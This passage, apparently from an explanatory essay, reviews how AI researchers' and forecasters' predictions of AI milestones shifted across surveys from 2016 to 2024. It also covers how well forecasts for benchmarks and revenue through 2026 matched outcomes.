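Some dates moved later only because a fitted curve cannot reach 50% until after the day of the survey. Poker, the history essay, all Atari games and grouping images were probably feasible before October 2023, but their dates all moved later, and will have to keep moving as long as AI Impacts keeps asking about these tasks.

For the longer comparison with 2016, there are three other possible explanations.

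Progress was slower than expected on laundry and Angry Birds, which the 2016 respondents thought AI would master within about five years, but not on poker, which a program mastered in the year they had forecast.

Different people answered the surveys, which had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. The 2022 respondents all came from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. The new venues probably made little difference, because the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. This comparison doesn't test whether the people at those two conferences had changed since 2016.

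A better test is to ask the same people twice. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed both people who had answered in 2016 and new respondents for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The returning group's 50% date for machines that can do every task moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The new respondents had similar views to the 2016 sample, so a change of sample is unlikely to be the main reason forecasts changed, at least up to 2019.

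**People answer "a few years from now".** If respondents always give the same wait, the date recedes by a year every year. The 2016 median answers make a rough test possible:

| Task | Wait in 2016 | Date in 2023 if the wait had not changed | Actual date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play World Series poker | 3 years | 2026 | 2028 or earlier |
| Fold laundry | 5 years | 2028 | By about 2030 |
| Sort longer lists | 5 years | 2028 | By about 2030 |
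| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 10 years | 2033 | 2030 to 2033 |
| Write simple Python code | 10 years | 2033 | 2028 or earlier |
| Write a bestselling novel | 33 years | 2056 | About 2030 |

The forecasts for the first four tasks are consistent with a constant wait, though the limits are loose. Those for the last two tasks, on which language models had made obvious progress, don't fit a constant wait at all. Researchers seem to revise a forecast when there is news about the task and otherwise repeat roughly the same delay. This agrees with Alexander's suspicion that many people in 2022 gave whatever delay sounded right for the task's difficulty.

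### The bestselling novel

The novel's date moved earlier each time, even while most of the other dates were receding:

| Survey | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2049 | 33 |
| 2022 | About 2038 | 16 |
| 2023 | About 2030 | 7 |

The 2049 date comes from the 2016 survey's own paper, published in 2018. If another source gives 2059 for that survey, 2049 is the better figure, because 2059 would mean a wait of 43 years from 2016.

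The forecast wait until AI could write a novel halved in the six years before ChatGPT and more than halved again in the next fourteen months. Little happened in those months that was specific to novels, but chatbots wrote fluent short texts, and researchers evidently took this as a sign that long ones would follow. That inference was reasonable, but little evidence about whole novels has appeared since.

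### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts published the next round of its survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

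The dates for the two broadest questions moved earlier again:

| Machines can do better and more cheaply than people | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

(Portfolio's figure for every task in 2022 is 2059, a year earlier than the one in Grace and colleagues' paper.)

The forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics moved later instead. Its 50% date was 2050 in the 2023 survey, and Todd puts the median answer in the 2024 survey at about 2054. The difference is too small to mean much, because Todd gives a median answer rather than an aggregate forecast, and only about 160 people answered the question if each respondent again saw four of the 39 tasks.

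The two 2024 dates also contradict each other. Researchers put machines doing every task better than people in 2042 and machines solving the famous mathematics problem about twelve years later, even though solving such problems is one of the tasks people do. In 2023 the mathematics date was also later, by three years. Largely different people answered the two questions, and nobody was asked to reconcile them, but a forecast that depends this much on which question people see is a weak guide to any particular year.

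Grace and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the gap between tasks and occupations, and from the effects of framing. They warn that experts have often forecast their own subjects poorly, and they see signs in their own data that these researchers are not accurate across the range of questions. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an informed guess, but they advise combining such guesses with other evidence, including trends, economic models, betting markets and professional forecasters' judgments.

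### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

At least two people have checked the 2016 task forecasts against events, and both found them fairly good.

Levermore judged which of the 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023, then compared his judgments with the experts' median probabilities. The experts had expected about nine achievements, and he counted ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. He also tested whether their forecasts were too early or too late overall. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

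Levermore's verdicts were probably generous for two of the ten tasks, easily searched factoids and sorting longer lists. Without those two, AI had achieved eight tasks, which is still close to nine. However, the total can be close even if the forecasts for individual tasks were wrong, because errors can cancel out, and a score of 0.21 is consistent with many such errors.

Alexander used a looser test. He counted a forecast as right whenever the outcome fell inside the experts' 90% range, which for many tasks extended far beyond 2023. By that test, Angry Birds was the only miss he found.

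Neither check covers the period after 2023, when AI improved much faster on several measures. The 2016 forecasts may therefore look better in these checks than they would today, especially in mathematics.

### An expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts. It also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events.

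One of its questions closely resembles the survey's task about an open problem. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. The panel's figures for earlier dates were 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. If the 2023 survey's forecast follows an exponential curve with a 50% date 27 years away, it too gives about 10% by the end of 2027:

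1 − 2^(−4.2/27) ≈ 0.10

The panel's question was easier, because AI only had to help, and its members answered about two years later, but they were no more confident about the near future than the survey's respondents had been. If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes proof, or the Riemann proof that a mathematician wrote with Claude, an event that both groups gave about a one in ten chance will have happened. That alone wouldn't discredit either group, since well-calibrated forecasters should expect some of the events they consider unlikely to happen.

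The median also doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In general, the public expected less progress than the experts, and the experts expected much less than the heads of the leading labs. Portfolio reports that the public gave the slower forecast on 71% of questions. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

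According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute initially misreported one headline result. It had asked the panel to predict other people's eventual judgment but presented the answers as direct probabilities. It corrected the report after readers complained.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey with much more exact questions. According to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They forecast results for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared with what happened:

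| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
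| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, three were too low and two were too high. This is the best evidence that not everybody underestimates AI. The respondents were unusual, though, because most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Late respondents also had an advantage, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which was more than half of the year's improvement.

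The SWE-bench result is weaker evidence of slow progress than it looks, because faulty problems may have held the scores down. In February 2026, OpenAI reported faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it had audited, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%, below the median forecast. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems lowered the scores, because other analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of the benchmark's problems.

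Revenue was the biggest surprise, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old. But the more optimistic respondents expected revenue to triple, and even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 would have given only $19 billion.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. One year of benchmark results therefore gave little evidence about which group's longer-term forecasts were better.

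These questions were also easier to answer well than those about the 39 tasks, because each had a current score, a recent trend and a deadline about a year away. Researchers who were asked in 2023 when AI would be able to serve a bank's callers had none of these.

### Todd's review

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed forecasts made over the previous 18 months, including his own for the LEAP panel, and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public were furthest off and that AI experts did somewhat better. He considered company leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

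| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

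Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table shows. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as trivial, when it can take as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%.

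His choice of date favours his conclusion. A forecast for December 2026 that was too low may already have been shown to be wrong by October, but one that was too high can't be until the year ends. He admits that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. He also chose the examples himself and didn't score every forecast by a single rule. Still, several results beat the forecasts by so much, and so long before the deadline, that the remaining months could hardly reverse the pattern.

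Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. He also reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace set out in *AI 2027*, a deliberately aggressive scenario.

A benchmark score can rise quickly without AI becoming equally useful at work. Epoch AI points out that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy, give fast feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, while real AI research may involve millions of lines of code. A forecaster could therefore be too cautious about benchmarks but about right, or even too hopeful, about jobs such as telephone banking. But revenue also grew faster than forecast, so customers evidently found more practical use for AI than even the AI Digest's enthusiastic respondents had expected.
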